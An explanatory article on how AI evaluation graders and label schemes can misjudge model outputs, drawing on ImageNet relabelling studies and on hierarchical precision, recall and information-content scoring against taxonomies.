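# When a Model and Its Grader Divide the World Differently: Label Mismatch in AI Evaluation

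## What does it mean for a model and its grader to use different categories?

AI developers test a model by giving it items such as photos or questions and comparing its outputs with stored answers. The grader, which does the comparing, can be one line of code that matches strings, a larger program, a second language model or a person. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes string matching as fast and cheap but brittle, because it rejects valid answers in an unexpected form. It matters whether a rejected output was actually bad, because people use test scores to judge which model is better, and in some kinds of training the scores also determine what the model learns.

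An output that fails is often wrong, but a true output can also fail because the model and the grader divide the world differently. A label scheme is the set of categories and accepted answers a grader uses, together with the rules for applying them. The reference label is the answer stored as correct for one item. An ontology is a way of dividing the world into things, kinds and parts. Every label scheme has an ontology built into it, usually without anyone having argued for it. For example, a scheme with "bicycle" and "motorcycle" but no "wheel" leaves wheels out of its ontology. A model's outputs also reflect an ontology, but they are indirect evidence of it.

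### Grading in four steps

Take a photo of a street with a road bike leaning against a railing and no motorcycle anywhere. The reference label is "bicycle". First the model produces an output in its own words. Then comes output mapping, which turns that free text into one of the scheme's categories. The grader compares the category with the reference label, and a scoring rule converts the result into a number. Here are six outputs a model might give:

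| Output | Relation to "bicycle" | True of the photo? |
|---|---|---|
| bike | synonym: another word for the same kind | yes |
| vehicle | hypernym: a broader kind | yes |
| road bike | hyponym: a narrower kind | yes |
| wheel | part of the bicycle | yes |
| street | another thing present | yes |
| motorcycle | error | no |

A grader that demands the exact string "bicycle" rejects all six.

"Vehicle", "bicycle" and "road bike" describe the same object at increasingly fine granularity. A finer label is easier to get wrong, because if the photo had shown a mountain bike, "road bike" would be false but "vehicle" would still be true. "Wheel" has a part-whole relation to "bicycle". A wheel is a part of a bicycle, not a kind of bicycle, so "wheel" is true of the photo but not of the object that "bicycle" names. Some categories also overlap without either containing the other. Gupta, Dollár and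 Girshick (2019), in *LVIS*, a dataset for finding and outlining objects in photos, give the example of a toy deer. If the toy deer is labeled only "toy", a detector that outputs "deer" is marked wrong.

A mismatch can enter at any of the four steps. At the output step, the model has to guess how much detail the grader requires. People who name objects freely tend to choose entry-level words, such as "dog" rather than "German shepherd", as *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) notes, but a benchmark with breed names as labels requires the more specific term. The same problem occurs in tests of command-line work. Anthropic describes an audit of one such test, Terminal-Bench, in which a task could ask for a script without naming a file path while the tests looked for it at one particular path, so a sound script saved elsewhere failed.

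Matching a model's output to the grader's categories automatically is difficult. In *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answers "I see a conifer" when the label is "Norway spruce". They placed 416 model outputs about plants and animals by hand on a tree of species and broader groups, then checked whether automatic methods chose the same positions. Exact string matching did so for 17.5% of the outputs. The best method, which combined string rules with a neural network's estimate of similarity in meaning, reached 47.1%. Many of its errors were close to the right position on the tree, but a grader that needs the exact category would still have the wrong one more than half the time.

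Different categories can have a large effect on scores. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave models the full list of 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, and asked them to pick one. Some outputs were not on the list. When the researchers counted those as wrong, the open model LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.4%. When they mapped each one to the nearest listed class, the same outputs scored 52.7%. GPT-4o, which gave fewer unlisted answers, moved from 75.4% to 76.4%. The mapping cut the gap between the two models from 32 points to about 24.

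Comparing a model's answer with the grader's label can fail even when the answer maps perfectly to a category in the grader's scheme. If the scheme includes "vehicle" as a category, the answer "vehicle" maps to it but doesn't match the label "bicycle", even though a bicycle is a vehicle.

The last factor is the scoring rule. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly ImageNet competition. For a time the organisers used a graded penalty, reasoning that mistaking one dog breed for another is less harmful than mistaking a dog for a container ship. They dropped it because it ranked the entrants in the same order as simpler measures did. That is a good reason if only the ranking matters, but matching rankings don't show that the individual verdicts were fair. A scoring rule can also be too generous. Kisel and colleagues count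 any prediction as correct when an image contains nothing from the class list.

### True, adequate, accepted

Let T be the answers that are true of the item, Q the answers in T that are detailed enough for the task, and A the answers the grader accepts. An answer about the wrong object is not in Q because it does not describe the object in question. The grader falsely rejects an answer that is in Q but not in A, and falsely accepts one that is in A but not in Q.

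Suppose the task is to name the main object in the street photo, finely enough to tell a bicycle from a motorcycle. Then, among the answers considered so far:

- T = {bicycle, bike, road bike, vehicle, wheel, street}
- Q = {bicycle, bike, road bike}
- A = {bicycle}, for an exact string match

The false rejections are "bike" and "road bike". The grader also rejects "vehicle", "wheel" and "street", but fairly, because they are true but inadequate for the task. If the task were instead to find out whether any vehicle is blocking the pavement, "vehicle" would enter Q and its rejection would become a false one, even though the photo and the grader had not changed. T depends on the world and on what words mean, A depends on the grader, and Q depends on what somebody wants the answer for. Most disputes about whether a grader was unfair are disputes about Q, which benchmark builders seldom write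 down. Anthropic proposes checking whether two domain experts, working independently, reach the same pass or fail verdict. If they don't, Q is probably not settled, and no grader can match it.

Widening A to reduce false rejections is an improvement only to the extent that the additions come from Q. A language model told to accept anything true of the photo would make A equal to T. It would then accept "bike" and "road bike", but also "vehicle", "wheel" and "street", which are three false acceptances under the original task.

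Programming shows that false acceptance is a real problem. For *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave software issues to an agent running the 2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent succeeded on 38% of them (±19 percentage points) by the project maintainers' own tests. Researchers then read 15 of its solutions by hand. None was ready to merge into the project, and they estimated that each would take a person an average of 42 minutes to fix. Any of the 15 that had passed the tests was a false acceptance if the task is to produce mergeable code, but some of them may belong in Q if the task is only to get the core function working.

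The opposite case can be just as debatable. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a simulated flight-booking problem because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for. Anthropic regards this as a better solution, but an airline might put it outside Q.

### Four causes of a recorded failure

Every failure looks the same in the results file, but the causes can differ. The model may be wrong, as with "motorcycle". The label may be wrong. If an annotator had stored "motorcycle" for the street photo by mistake, a model that answered "bicycle" would fail. The model may have used a different word for the same concept, as with "bike". Or it may have named a different concept that also fits the photo, as with "vehicle", "road bike", "wheel" and "street".

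Each cause needs a different fix. A list of synonyms fixes the "bike" failure but not the "wheel" one. Correcting labels helps only where the labels are wrong. Further training is the right fix for "motorcycle", but if the developer uses it for the other failures, the model mostly learns the grader's vocabulary.

A mismatch can reflect a true difference of ontology only if the model's answer is a different concept that also fits, and even then a single output proves little. A model that answers "street" may divide the scene exactly as the label scheme does but name a different item. A coarse answer such as "vehicle" is also weak evidence of a coarse ontology, because the model may still be able to tell bicycles from motorcycles. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It used a language model to sort vision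 models' answers about images into wrong answers and answers correct at various levels of detail. Most were correct but generic. Drawing 64 answers per image instead of one showed that the model could be substantially more precise than it usually was. The researchers guess that broad terms are more common in the training data.

Telling the causes apart generally requires going back to the individual items. *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (2025) examined 282 responses from OpenAI's o1 to questions about sets of images. About 18% of the errors were answers that differed from the reference but that some annotators would have accepted. This is a reason for caution about the benchmark's scores, but the category combines differences in wording with differences in concepts, and the annotators themselves disagreed about whether to accept these answers. Kisel and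 colleagues made clearer distinctions when they relabelled ImageNet photos. They recorded whether the original label was still among the valid ones, and whether an image had one valid label, several or none. These records distinguish a wrong label from one of several valid labels.

### Where label schemes come from

Many label schemes are based on WordNet, a lexical database that psychologists at Princeton began in 1985. It groups words with roughly the same meaning into "synsets", gives each synset a short definition, and links synsets as broader and narrower kinds or as parts and wholes. Builders of image datasets have used it as an ontology, though its creators did not present it as one.

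For the ImageNet challenge, Russakovsky and colleagues chose 1,000 synsets such that none was an ancestor of another. The list therefore cannot contain both "vehicle" and "bicycle", which removes one source of conflict within it, but a model can still output "vehicle". The rule also doesn't exclude parts of objects that have their own class. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) points out that "car wheel" and "sports car" are both classes.

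ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, but the label proposed for each photo came from a search query. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. The builders typed the name of a class into several search engines, and that name became the proposed label for every image returned. Paid workers then saw a description of that one class above a grid of images and ticked those that contained such an object. They never chose between labels, and they did not know what the other classes were. A worker shown the street photo under "bicycle" would confirm that label, and the same worker would have confirmed "wheel" if the photo had turned up under that query. The stored label records which class the worker was asked about, but a grader later treats it as the answer to what the photo shows.

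Other schemes come from written guidelines. For *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) collected 272 candidate names from an earlier dataset, a list of common words for visible objects, and children aged 4 to 8 who named everything they could see around them. The researchers scored each candidate for frequency, usefulness and variety, and ended with 91. Three other decisions explain most of the bicycle table. They used only entry-level names, which rules out "vehicle" and "road bike" as labels. They left out "stuff" without clear boundaries, giving "street" as an example. They also postponed labeling object parts, such as wheels, though they said parts would be useful for many applications. These were sensible choices for a dataset about locating whole objects, but the lack of a "street" label doesn't mean that an image contains no street.

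Knowledge graphs, which are databases of entities joined by relations such as "subclass of", are another source. A kind can have several parents in these graphs. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues needed a tree with one parent per kind, so they took the Wikidata graph, kept the longest path from the root to each entry, and broke ties at random. For some entries, the random tie-breaking determined which broader answers counted as ancestors of the label.

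Datasets often store one label per item, mostly because collecting more is expensive. Russakovsky and colleagues calculate that asking whether each of 200 categories is present in each of 60,000 images would take 12 million questions, 80 times the effort of attaching one label to each of 150,000 images. Gupta and colleagues, who had 164,000 images and more than 1,000 categories, add that money would not fully solve the problem, because many of these yes-or-no judgements are ambiguous and annotators would disagree. They therefore evaluated a detector on a category only in images that people had specifically checked for that category.

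The ImageNet organisers settled for a simpler rule, which allowed five guesses per image and counted the image as correct if any guess matched the label. They did this because an image labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and an algorithm has no way to determine which of the two the label names. On the street photo, a model could list "street", "wheel" and "bicycle" and be marked correct. It would also be marked correct if it listed "bicycle" and four things that are not there. Tsipras and colleagues found that the rule compensates for most of the confusion in photos with several objects, but inflates accuracy on photos with only one, where the extra guesses are errors that are not penalised.

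## How often is an image classifier marked wrong for a defensible label?

We can answer this question with numbers for ImageNet, because several teams have re-examined its photos and recorded which labels fit. Researchers usually test on the validation set, which has 50 photos for each of the 1,000 classes and one stored label per photo. The standard score, top-1 accuracy, is the share of photos for which a model's top guess matches the stored label.

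In the most thorough relabelling, from 2026, about one stored label in eight was wrong and a third of the photos had more than one valid label. At least a third of the recorded errors made by EVA-02, a leading classifier trained on ImageNet, were defensible answers. But correcting the labels raised its accuracy by only 0.05 points, because almost as many of its answers had been marked right for matching a wrong label.

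### Relabelling from 2020 to 2022

The original annotators confirmed one proposed label at a time and, according to Tsipras and colleagues, were told to ignore any other object in the photo. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) let people compare labels instead, using candidates proposed by image models. Where all the models' predictions matched the original label, which was about half the time, the researchers kept it without asking anyone. For each of the other photos, five people judged which of up to eight candidates were present. The researchers dropped photos for which no label survived, leaving 57,553 labels for 46,837 photos.

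The relabeling also introduced a form of permissive scoring, which counts an output as correct if it matches any one of several accepted labels. By then, when one of the best models disagreed with the original label and the new labels supported only one of the two, they supported the model's answer more often than not.

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), three trained labellers judged every distinct prediction that 72 models had made on about 40,000 photos, 182,597 predictions in all. Shankar and colleagues found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the validation photos. Accepting any correct label raised the median model's score by 8.9 points but changed the ranking of models little. By 2022 the best models scored about 97% under this kind of scoring, and researchers who reviewed every answer still marked wrong for a few top models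 judged that nearly half were not mistakes.

For their 2024 catalogue of ImageNet's flaws, Kisel and colleagues compared the published corrections to its labels. Only 33% of the validation photos had received identical labels from every study that reviewed them. Each team had decided for itself what the class names meant.

### Starting again from the class definitions

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 photos and re-examined the class definitions. They trained seven annotators, none an expert in the subjects of the photos, and sorted the classes into 97 groups so that easily confused ones would be labelled together. Before labelling a group, the annotator looked through its photos and wrote down what each class contained in practice. For example, WordNet defines the class "ear, spike, capitulum" as a spike of grain, but most of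 its photos show corn.

The annotator then drew boxes around the objects in each photo and gave each box every class that fitted. The software suggested boxes from an object detector and 20 classes from OpenCLIP, a model that scores how well a photo matches each class name. At first the annotators were told to label everything they could find, down to car wheels a few dozen pixels across. The results depended on how hard each person looked, so the team limited labeling to objects that stand out at first viewing. The team settled cases like the toy deer by adopting a convention that toys and drawings get the label of the thing they depict, plus a tag marking them as renditions.

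| New labels for the photo | Photos | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One valid label, same as the original | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several valid labels, including the original | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One valid label, original wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several valid labels, original not among them | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class present | 1,886 | 3.8% |

About 12% of the photos have wrong labels, including the 3.8% with no valid class, and 33.3% have several valid labels. The share with several valid labels is much higher than in earlier relabellings, which Volkov and colleagues attribute to their initially exhaustive approach. It therefore depends partly on how closely people looked. A second pass using the final guidelines was unfinished at publication, and they expected it to make only minor changes.

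### What was wrong with the labels

Some labels are wrong. One photo labeled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, which looks nearly identical to a non-expert. The annotators confirmed this by tracing the photo to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A model that answered "sidewinder" was right under the dataset's own categories.

Such errors cluster in particular classes. An expert who relabelled four classes from the weasel family for Kisel and colleagues found that the labels were correct for 68% of "mink" photos, 44% of "weasel", 32% of "polecat" and 2% (one of fifty) of "black-footed ferret". Most of the other "black-footed ferret" photos show domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own. Similarly, every validation photo in the "canoe" class shows a kayak, and there is no "kayak" class. OpenCLIP recognised 48% of these photos when the researchers named the class "canoe" and 100%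 when they renamed it "kayak".

Many more photos contain several objects that each have a class. In one photo labelled "computer mouse", Volkov and colleagues also labelled a keyboard, its space bar, a desk, a phone, a T-shirt, a hoodie and a window shade. The original label is correct but incomplete. A label also may not name the main subject. Shankar and colleagues describe a photo labelled "picket fence" in which the fence is in the background and a groom and a gown are in front. Kisel and colleagues found 29 pairs of pixel-identical validation photos in which the two copies have different labels, so a classifier that gives both copies the same label is marked wrong on at least one of them.

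Other class names are near-synonyms. WordNet defines a laptop as a portable computer small enough to use in your lap, and a notebook as a small compact portable computer. When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP on the training photos labelled "laptop", it classified 36% as laptops and 45% as notebooks. "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" are also separate classes. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the photos in both classes show sunglasses.

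Both 2026 relabellings handle such pairs with an equivalence set, a list of class pairs in which either name counts as correct whenever the other is valid. But some pairs in the list that Kisel and colleagues published are not synonyms. For example, the list pairs bookstore with library and seashore with lakeshore, which are different things that people often can't tell apart in a photo. "Library" is a reasonable guess for a bookstore, but it is still false. If the equivalence set is meant to remove false rejections, pairs like these also add some false acceptances.

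Finally, one class can contain another. An African elephant with tusks is also a "tusker", and an agaric is also a "mushroom". Volkov and colleagues had annotators choose the most specific class and added the broader one automatically, so both answers count as correct. This helps only when the broader category is itself a class. There is no "dog" class, so a model that answers "dog" for a terrier gets credit only if the output mapping happens to pick the right breed. Giving such answers partial credit requires a score based on a taxonomy.

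### Why the scores of some models barely change

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models against the old and the new labels, leaving out the photos with no valid class. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL are language models that accept images. SigLIP 2, like OpenCLIP, matches photos with class names. EfficientNet-L2 and EVA-02 are classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Change |
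|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.82% | 90.52% | +0.70 |
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and EVA-02 falls from 18.8 points to 13.7, probably because EVA-02 was trained on photos labeled by much the same procedure as the validation photos. It could therefore learn that procedure's labeling patterns, including its mistakes.

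Beyer and colleagues had tested for this in 2020. They imagined an "unbiased oracle" that knows every valid label for a photo and picks one at random. Photos in the class "desktop computer" nearly always show a monitor and usually a keyboard and a desk too, so the oracle would match the stored label only 29.9% of the time. Two of the best models at the time matched it 71.1% of the time. Better object recognition can't explain the gap, because the oracle already knows everything in the picture. The models had learned which of the objects ImageNet's labels tend to name. Some of that may be legitimate, since naming the most prominent object would also beat a random choice. But what the models learned also raises their scores on images whose labels nobody would defend.

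Going by the counts that Volkov and colleagues published, EVA-02 gave a valid label on about 1,400 of the 4,150 photos where the original label was wrong but some other class was valid. All of these answers had been marked wrong under the original labels, and they make up a third of the model's roughly 4,170 recorded errors. Correcting them should have raised its score by almost 3 points. The score rose by 0.05, so EVA-02 must have lost credit on nearly as many photos as it gained credit on. It could lose credit only where it had matched a wrong original label, which means it did so on at least 1,370 photos.

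By the same counts, at least 18% of GPT-5.4's recorded errors were defensible. The share is smaller than EVA-02's because GPT-5.4 made three times as many errors. Where the original label was wrong, GPT-5.4 gave a valid label more often than EVA-02 did, 46% of the time against 36% on photos with one valid label and 40% against 30% on photos with several. EVA-02 was far ahead only where the original label was valid. These figures assume that the new labels are correct, but the annotators may be wrong in some of the cases where EVA-02 agrees with the original label and not with them.

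### Answers that are not on the list

An earlier, partial relabelling by the same group found larger gains. Kisel and colleagues covered 625 classes, leaving out most wildlife except dogs. The accuracy of PaliGemma 2, the weakest language model they tested, rose from 37.1% to 47.9%. GPT-4o rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, but EVA-02 fell by 0.1 points.

Part of the gain comes from how photos with no valid class were scored. Under the new labels, every model was marked correct on these photos, which made up 4.3% of the set, and this can add up to 4.3 points to a model's score. Models that had matched few of the old labels on those photos benefit most. Volkov and colleagues excluded such photos, so the smaller gains they report are the better estimate.

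The same paper counted the answers outside the class list, which earlier researchers had treated as errors. LLaVA-OneVision gave such an answer for 26.8% of the photos and GPT-4o for 5.3%. For both models, over a third of these answers consisted of words from a class name, so the model had often just shortened a name. Output mapping turned 44% of LLaVA-OneVision's unlisted answers and 34% of GPT-4o's into valid labels.

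GPT-4o answered outside the list of classes about four times as often on photos with no valid class (16.4%) as on photos with exactly one (4.0%). For photos with no valid class, such an answer may be the most accurate one possible.

The prompt also affects the score. When GPT-4o described photos in its own words, without a list of classes, and the mapping then chose a class, it scored 70.9% against the original labels. It scored 76.4% with both the list and the mapping. LLaVA-OneVision, however, did better with free description than with the list. Volkov and colleagues used free description for all their language models, so the mapping, rather than recognition, may account for some of the remaining 13.7-point gap between GPT-5.4, at 77.6%, and EVA-02, but nobody has measured how much.

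### How far can the new labels be trusted?

Kisel and colleagues checked their corrections by having annotators re-examine the photos whose original label they had rejected. For each photo, the annotator saw the original label, the new label and the predictions of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2, in random order and without their sources. Where GPT-4o had disagreed with the new labels, the annotators adopted its label or added it to theirs in about half of cases (52.6% for photos with one new label, 49.5% for photos with several). They judged the new label completely wrong for 50.6% of the disputed photos that had only one.

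These were hard photos chosen because of a disagreement, so the rate does not apply to the whole dataset. But it shows that a careful correction can be about as doubtful as the label it replaces. A small experiment in the same paper also suggests this. GPT-4o was given 36 photos whose original and corrected labels conflicted, and chose from four options that included both labels. It picked the corrected label 52% of the time.

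The annotators' labels may also have shifted toward the models' predictions. Annotators saw OpenCLIP's guesses during the main relabelling and language models' predictions during the second pass. The predictions were optional and anonymous, but Volkov and colleagues accept that they may have influenced people. This could favour the kinds of model that gained most. Neither paper reports the obvious control, which is to have other people label the same photos without suggestions.

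The weasel family provides a partial check because an expert labeled those photos. On 159 photos, GPT-4o scored 64.2% with the original labels and 84.3% with the expert's, while EVA-02 scored 73.6% and 80.5%. This is the same pattern, and it reverses the two models' order, but the sample is tiny and comes from some of the worst classes in the dataset.

Volkov and colleagues also scored the models against the earlier relabellings, and the results depend a good deal on whose corrections one uses:

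| Source of labels | Photos with several valid labels | GPT-5.4 | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 14.9% | 77.5% | 91.4% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 18.3% | 78.2% | 96.3% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 21.6% | 73.9% | 84.7% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 33.3% | 77.6% | 91.4% |

The gap between the two models ranges from about 11 to 18 points. Differences in how many photos the label sets cover explain little of this variation, because EVA-02 scores between 91.0% and 91.4% on all of these subsets when graded against Volkov and colleagues' labels. EVA-02 does best on the labels that Shankar and colleagues made by reviewing the predictions of ImageNet models, possibly because a label could enter their set only if one of those models had predicted it.

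### Does permissive scoring explain the gains?

Accepting more labels raises scores even if the models don't change. When Volkov and colleagues accepted only the largest object's label on the 16,666 photos with several valid labels, GPT-5.4 scored 51.2%. Its score rose to 72.1% when they accepted the labels of the two largest objects, and to 77.2% when they accepted every valid label. With the same changes, EVA-02's score rose from 58.8% to 84.7% and then to 91.1%.

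Accuracy stays fairly level as the number of valid labels grows. GPT-5.4 scores 76.7% on photos with two labels and 79.0% on photos with six or more. This is weak evidence that extra labels don't inflate scores, because photos with many labels tend to be cluttered and hard. The extra chances of a match may be making up for the extra difficulty.

At least 1.3 points of GPT-5.4's 5.1-point gain come from photos whose original label was valid and for which the annotators accepted additional labels. Those points are deserved if the task is to name something in the photo. But if the task is to name the main subject, a model that answers "window shade" for the photo of the computer mouse has probably not done what was asked.

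But permissive scoring can't be the whole reason the gap between the models shrank. In the comparison by object size, EVA-02 gains more from it than GPT-5.4 does. And on the photos with exactly one valid label, where scoring is permissive only about the equivalent pairs, GPT-5.4 scores 77.9% and EVA-02 91.5%. The gap there is 13.7 points, the same as on the full set.

### Single-object crops

Testing only on photos with one label leaves out a third of the dataset, so Volkov and colleagues also built a strict test from crops of single objects, including objects in crowded photos, in which a model gets one guess and only one label is correct. To make the crops, they discarded any annotator-drawn box that overlapped another, then expanded each remaining box in all four directions as far as it could go without touching another box. Each of the 38,628 resulting crops contains exactly one annotated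 object and covers, on average, 82% of the photo.

Every model they ran did worse on the crops than on whole photos. EVA-02 dropped from 91.4% to 77.8%, the largest SigLIP 2 from 89.0% to 78.9%, and Gemma 4, a language model from Google, from 75.4% to 65.8%. EVA-02's lead over Gemma 4 shrank from 16 points to 12, and SigLIP 2 moved ahead of EVA-02. They left out GPT-5.4 for lack of computing resources.

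Cropping changes the picture as well as the scoring, so this result can't be read as the true ranking with the label problem removed. EVA-02 learned from whole photos, and it lost 33.5 points when the researchers cropped tightly around each object, compared with 15.7 for Gemma 4. Unfamiliar framing could account for some of the smaller gap. The procedure also discards overlapping boxes, such as those around a wheel and its car or a space bar and its keyboard, which excludes many of the photos where the label could name either a part or the whole.

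Another strict test keeps the whole photo. Annotators marked as "dominant" the objects that a viewer notices immediately, and in 323 photos with several valid labels, all the dominant objects shared one label. When only that label counted as correct, GPT-5.4 scored 79.6% and EVA-02 scored 74.3%. The prompt matters here because it told the language models to name the dominant object, and EVA-02 cannot receive such an instruction. Among the other language models, Gemma 4 scored above EVA-02, at 82.0%, and Qwen3-VL scored below it, at 67.8%. The size of the gap, and even which model leads, therefore depends on what the test requires.

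### Errors in benchmarks built on ImageNet

Other benchmarks inherit these problems. Some reuse ImageNet's photos and labels, for instance by distorting the photos to test robustness. Others collect new photos but keep some or all of the 1,000 classes, along with their overlaps and misleading names. ImageNetV2, for example, contains 10,000 new photos gathered by closely imitating the original procedure.

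Volkov and colleagues estimated the label errors in six benchmarks of the second kind without relabelling them. They looked only at images that GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, which tend to make different mistakes, labelled the same way. The shared label was wrong 4.7% of the time on ImageNet with the new labels, and it conflicted with the stored label 11.2% of the time on ImageNetV2. If the models are equally reliable on both sets, the excess must come from bad labels, at least 436 of them in ImageNetV2. The same calculation gives 2,861 for ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 51,000 images. Across the six benchmarks, the rate of conflict was 1.7 to 5.8 times the rate on ImageNet.

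The researchers' claim that these are lower bounds assumes equal reliability, and there is evidence against that assumption. In 2020 Shankar and colleagues had people check the labels of both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, then tested models and humans trained for the task on the two sets. The humans did about equally well on both, but the models did 5 to 8 points worse on ImageNetV2, even when any valid label was accepted. If ImageNetV2's photos are harder for models, two models will also agree on a wrong answer more often there, and some of the 436 supposed label errors would be model errors.

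## How can a free-text label be scored against a taxonomy?

A taxonomy arranges categories in a tree, from broad at the root to narrow at the leaves. A grader can find the model's answer and the reference label on the tree and give credit for the part of the path they share, so "dog" can earn partial credit for a photo labeled "terrier".

Scoring a free-text label against a taxonomy works reasonably well if the grader measures separately how much of the answer is false and how much of the label the answer leaves out. A single combined score can rank a false answer above a true one. The larger practical problem is mapping the text to the right place in the taxonomy, because each mapping error raises or lowers the model's score.

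### Precision and recall on a tree

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues use two measures from 2006 research on sorting texts into categories. Both start from ancestor sets. The ancestor set of a node contains the node itself and everything above it, up to the root. If P is the ancestor set of the model's answer and G is that of the label, then:

- hierarchical precision, hP = |P ∩ G| / |P|, is the share of the answer's path that also lies on the label's path
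- hierarchical recall, hR = |P ∩ G| / |G|, is the share of the label's path that the answer covers
- hierarchical F1, hF = 2 · hP · hR / (hP + hR), is the harmonic mean of the two, and for a single answer it equals 2|P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|)

Suppose the label is "Norway spruce" and its path has seven nodes: entity, organism, plant, tree, conifer, spruce, Norway spruce. The answer "conifer" has a path of five nodes, all on the label's path, so its precision is 5/5 and its recall is 5/7. The answer "oak" has the path entity, organism, plant, tree, broadleaf, oak. Four of those six nodes are on the label's path, so its precision is 4/6 and its recall is 4/7.

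| Answer | True of the Norway spruce? | hP | hR | hF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spruce | yes | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Serbian spruce | no | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| conifer | yes | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| oak | no | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| plant | yes | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| organism | yes | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

The precision column separates the true answers from the false ones perfectly, but the hF column ranks some false answers above true ones. "Oak" is false but scores higher than both "plant" and "organism", and "Serbian spruce", the wrong species, scores higher than "conifer".

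Zhao, Puig and colleagues (2017), in *Open Vocabulary Scene Parsing*, present the same formula as a way to penalise answers that are too specific. In their tree, "guitar" and "piano" are both at depth 10 and "musical instrument" is at depth 8. When the label is "guitar", "piano" scores 0.80 and "musical instrument" 0.89. They say this agrees with human judgement, and it does, but they chose the most favourable comparison. A false answer always scores below the most specific category it shares with the label, which here is "musical instrument". It can still score above vaguer true answers. With the same label, a true answer at depth 6 would score 0.75, less than "piano".

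The choice of measure also determines when a model should guess. Suppose a model is certain that a tree is a spruce and has a hunch about the species. Under hF, "spruce" scores 0.92, a correct species 1.00 and a wrong one 0.86, so guessing raises the expected score if the model is more than 46% sure. Under recall, a wrong species scores the same as "spruce", so guessing can't lower the score. Under precision, guessing never raises the score. Somebody who wants to know whether a mushroom is edible should therefore use a different measure from somebody sorting holiday photos.

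Precision can also be misleading, because it penalizes a correct answer that is more specific than the label. If an annotator wrote "conifer" and the model correctly answers "Norway spruce", two of the answer's seven nodes are missing from the label's path, so precision falls to 0.71. The formula counts those two nodes as false even though the label is just too general to confirm them.

The measures also work for images with several labels. *Automatic Iconographic Annotation of Medieval Illuminations* (2026), which tests models on naming the subjects of manuscript illustrations, combines the ancestor sets of all the labels into one set and those of all the answers into another. If a model lists both "Norway spruce" and "oak" for the spruce photo, its answer set has nine nodes, seven of them shared with the label set, so its recall is 1.00 but its precision drops to 0.78. ImageNet's five-guess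 rule does not penalize extra wrong guesses.

### How the shape of the tree changes the score

A taxonomy could reasonably include a level called "vascular plant" between "plant" and "tree". Adding it would change the scores even if the photo, the label and the answers stayed the same. "Oak" would rise from 0.62 to 0.67 because it shares one more node with the label, while "organism" would fall from 0.44 to 0.40. If the new level went between "spruce" and "Norway spruce" instead, "conifer" would fall from 0.83 to 0.77. Adding finer distinctions to the taxonomy can therefore change which of two models scores higher.

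Real taxonomies are uneven in this way. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues tested models on a species tree from an expert catalogue and a tree they extracted from Wikidata. They acknowledge that even the expert tree divides some branches more finely than others, which makes averages over the whole tree hard to interpret. They suggest asking experts to weight each step by the size of the difference in meaning it represents, but they didn't try this.

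Nodes at the top of the tree can also inflate scores. Every answer shares the root with every label, so "bicycle", on the path entity, artefact, vehicle, bicycle, gets an hF of 0.18 for a photo of a spruce. The study of medieval illustrations therefore reports a second measure alongside hF that gives no credit for sharing only the root. *Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning* (2026) uses the formulas of Snæbjarnarson and colleagues but drops kingdom and phylum, because they are the same for every sample in its data. A bird species has eight nodes on its path in the species tree (root, kingdom, phylum, class, order, family, genus, species), and "bird" is the fourth, so always answering "bird" gives a recall of 0.50, which falls to 0.33 when kingdom and phylum are dropped.

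Zhao and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't count levels. They define the information content of a kind as −log P, where P is how often the kind occurs in the dataset, including all its narrower kinds. The score is twice the information content of the narrowest kind that covers both answer and label, divided by the sum of the information contents of the answer and the label. They designed it for datasets in which a few classes dominate, but it also keeps scores from changing when a level is inserted into the taxonomy. Suppose half of all photos show a plant, 1 in 8 a tree, 1 in 32 a conifer, 1 in 64 an oak and 1 in 256 a Norway spruce. The information contents are then 1, 3, 5, 6 and 8 bits. If the label is "Norway spruce", the answer "conifer" scores 0.77, "oak" 0.43 and "plant" 0.22, and adding "vascular plant" between "plant" and "tree" changes none of these scores.

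"Oak" still scores higher than "plant", and by a wider margin than before. Weighting the levels makes the score less arbitrary, but it doesn't separate false labels from vague ones. It also makes the score depend on the dataset, so the same answer to the same photo would get a different score in a dataset with more conifers.

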